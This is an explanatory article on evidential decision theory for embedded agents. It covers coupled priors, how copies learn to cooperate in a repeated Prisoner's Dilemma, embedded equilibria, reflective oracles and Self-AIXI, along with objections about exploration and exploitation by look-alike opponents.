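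An environment, in this sense, gives the probabilities of the agent's *percepts*, its observations and rewards, for any actions it takes. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with *universes*, which also give the probabilities of the agent's own actions. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it after each action as well as each percept. Let ρ be the average of the universes, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. When the agent takes action a after history h, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each universe λ by

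λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

An agent that treats its own action as evidence gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action. If other players in those universes resemble the agent, its predictions about them change too.

The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff according to ρ(e | h, a), the probability of the next percept e given the history h and the action a. This rule comes from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which studies agents that alternate between acting and observing. The paper gives one natural extension of causal decision theory to this setting and two of evidential decision theory, in which the agent conditions either on its next action alone or on its whole policy. Meulemans and colleagues use the single-action version. A causal agent would update its beliefs about universes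 only on percepts.

Beliefs are *coupled* if information about the agent's policy is also information about its environment. For a universe made up of policy π and environment ν, the paper measures this by

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w gives prior probabilities. For instance, suppose there are two equally likely policies and the agent is certain that the other player shares its policy. Each matching pair has probability 1/2, where independence would give 1/4, so the measure is log 2, or one bit.

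If the prior is not coupled, the agent behaves exactly like one that leaves itself out of the environment. In a repeated game, such agents approach a Nash equilibrium under the same conditions as Kalai and Lehrer's players. Any new way to reach cooperation therefore requires a coupled prior.

### How two copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose players care only about the current round. They add 1 to the usual payoffs, which doesn't affect the players' choices. The players are copies of each other but don't know it. Each assigns prior probability α to the other using the same deterministic policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from some distribution.

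Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects for the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. If the player defects in each of those rounds, a copy is certain to do the same, while an independent policy does so with probability m_k. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m_k.

If s is the resulting probability of a copy, then q_C − q_D = s, because only a copy's move depends on the player's own. The player cooperates once s exceeds 1/2, which means

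α > m_k / (1 + m_k).

Suppose that m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, so that a tenth of all policies keep defecting and half of the rest drop out in each round. With α = 0.2, the condition requires m_k to be below 0.25. Its values after one, two and three rounds are 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21, so the players defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. Each further matching move makes it more likely that the other player is a copy, so they never return to defecting. With α = 0.05, the players defect forever, because m_k would have to be below about 0.053 and it always stays above 0.1.

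This cooperation does not depend on fear of punishment, as it does with grim triggers, because the players ignore the future.

### Embedded equilibria

The paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is the best by the evidential rule given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict how the game will go. In the ε-version, beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to ε. Players of a repeated game approach such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability.

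An *embedded equilibrium* requires more agreement between the players. They know each other's policies and share a probability distribution over how those policies might be related. If a player considers an action it never takes, it uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. When all players of a repeated game start with the same prior, their play also approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium.

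In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, suppose both cooperate with probability 1 − e and both defect with probability e. In the limit as e goes to 0, both cooperate for certain, but each still believes that if it defected, the other would too. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 0, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. The table compares embedded equilibrium with the older concepts.

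| Kind of equilibrium | What a player expects if it deviates | Can copies cooperate in one round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others keep their strategies | No |
| Correlated | The others follow the advice they received | No |
| Embedded | The others may change, as the shared distribution implies | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | The others may change, as the player's own beliefs imply | Yes |

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a distribution in which the policies are unrelated. Mutual defection therefore remains possible.

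Meulemans and colleagues prove that when players do not know the game and must learn its rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, so the subjective concept excludes almost nothing in this setting. These beliefs can be dogmatic, like those of the agents that played Matching Pennies without knowing what game it was.

A causal agent can also learn to cooperate in this setting. Suppose it gives prior probability α to an environment that copies its action. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates in the long run if α is above the same limit as before. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, but it makes the same moves as an evidential agent that correctly suspects it is playing against a copy.

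### A prior that contains the agents themselves

These convergence results need a prior broad enough to include universes that contain the agents. Meulemans and colleagues construct one by adapting the way reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem. Their prior is a mixture over all programs that can query the oracle and that generate both actions and percepts. This class again contains the agents that best-respond to the mixture. The agents approach a correlated version of the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's private observations serve as its advice.

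They also propose the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. A query consists of a history, a bit and a threshold, and the oracle answers whether the mixture gives the bit a probability above the threshold after that history. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability equals the threshold.

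This device avoids an arbitrary feature of reflective oracles, which have to assign an output to programs that never halt. The inductor leaves the missing probability unassigned. However, all agents must use the same prior, and each program must fix a limit on its queries for the next bit before making any. An agent therefore cannot plan exactly over an infinite future, but agents that look further and further ahead, with growing accuracy, still converge. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every prior of a broad type, but do not know whether it is unique.

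The prior that favours short programs is always coupled, whatever programming language one uses to measure length. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe that contains that policy and a near-copy takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one that contains two unrelated policies of this length takes about 2,000. The paper proves that the degree of coupling can be arbitrarily large.

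This theorem shows that some universes are strongly coupled, but it does not imply that the agents cooperate, because copies may not have enough weight in a particular game. Meulemans and colleagues note that a strongly coupled prior can make exactly the same predictions as an uncoupled one. Their convergence theorem for agents with a reflective oracle does not select a cooperative equilibrium either. In the repeated game where the copies learned to cooperate, α was an assumption.

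### Agents with a separate model of themselves

An agent can predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about anyone else. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that uses a mixture of policies to predict itself and a separate mixture of environments. Its actions update only the policy mixture, and its percepts update only the environment mixture. It chooses the next action that would be best if it later behaved as the policy mixture predicts. As that mixture learns to predict these improved choices, the agent's behaviour can approach that of an agent that plans the whole future.

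Catt and colleagues did not show that their agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with a reflective oracle, as do Meulemans and colleagues. In Wyeth and colleagues' work, each player also assumes that the others' strategies are independent draws from a class. A player therefore learns nothing from its own move about the others' simultaneous moves, and it defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

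Planning one step at a time carries another risk. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could either swim or drown. If it does not trust itself to swim, it may never jump, and so never learn that it would have swum. Catt and colleagues had ruled out such cases with an assumption that they conjectured holds for all reasonable classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this conjecture by constructing an environment in which agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead never learn to act optimally.

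Wyeth nevertheless prefers one-step planning because it does not assume that an agent will control its future actions. For example, a robot might clean up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms corrupts its behaviour. AIXI would keep entering these rooms with a plan to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there. Wyeth's agent predicts its actions with a reflective oracle and a single mixture over actions and percepts, and chooses by the evidential rule.

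Wyeth also shows that separate and joint beliefs differ less than they seem to. With a reflective oracle, each kind of mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The class of environments includes one that makes the same predictions about percepts as the joint mixture. Wyeth concludes that an agent with separate beliefs can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, that an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it is not, and that the difference between them is an inductive bias. This difference can still determine how agents act, as in the repeated game, where it made the players with α = 0.2 cooperate and those with α = 0.05 defect.

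Wyeth expects evidential learning to matter in games against copies and suggests using a cooperative oracle for these games, but has not studied them. The post also states a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but Wyeth later marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Objections to the evidence

Two players who always cooperate never see what happens when one of them defects. If each believes that the other would defect too, cooperating is best, but if each believes that the other would still cooperate, defecting is best. The history of play fits both beliefs equally well. Wyeth's mixture gives every finite history positive probability, so the agent always has some prediction about an action it has not taken. It is an open question how the agent behaves when learning drives the probability of an action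 very close to zero.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, could correct false beliefs about untried actions. They leave adapting such methods to coupled beliefs for future work. Exploration could also destroy cooperation. If two copies of an agent occasionally defect because of independent coin flips, each will find that when it defects, the other usually still cooperates. Each will then learn that its own defection is not evidence about whether the other defects, and will lose its reason to cooperate.

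Another objection is that the outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues reply that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. However, this compares a copy with only one alternative, whereas 1 − α is the total weight of all independent policies. If it takes c extra bits to specify that the other player is a copy, the odds of a copy are about 1 to 2ᶜ, however long the policies are. The value of c depends on the programming language, and in the numerical example above, the players would cooperate from the seventh round on if c = 3 but always defect if c = 4.

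Opponents that only look similar can exploit an evidential agent. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability s and otherwise always defects. Cooperating yields 2s − 1 on average and defecting yields 0, so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/2. An opponent that always defects then gets 2, while a copy gets 1.

Repeated play limits how much the agent can lose to an opponent that is not a copy of it. In the example with α = 0.2, the agent defects for three rounds, so a constant defector would match its moves just as a copy would. In the fourth round the agent cooperates and gets −1, while the defector gets 2. A copy with the same deterministic policy would have cooperated too, so the agent now knows that it faces someone else and defects from then on. An opponent that also defects for the first three rounds does better to cooperate from the fourth round on if it values each round more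 than half as much as the one before. If the policies could randomise, a single mismatch would be weaker evidence, and an opponent posing as a copy could defect occasionally before the agent stopped cooperating.
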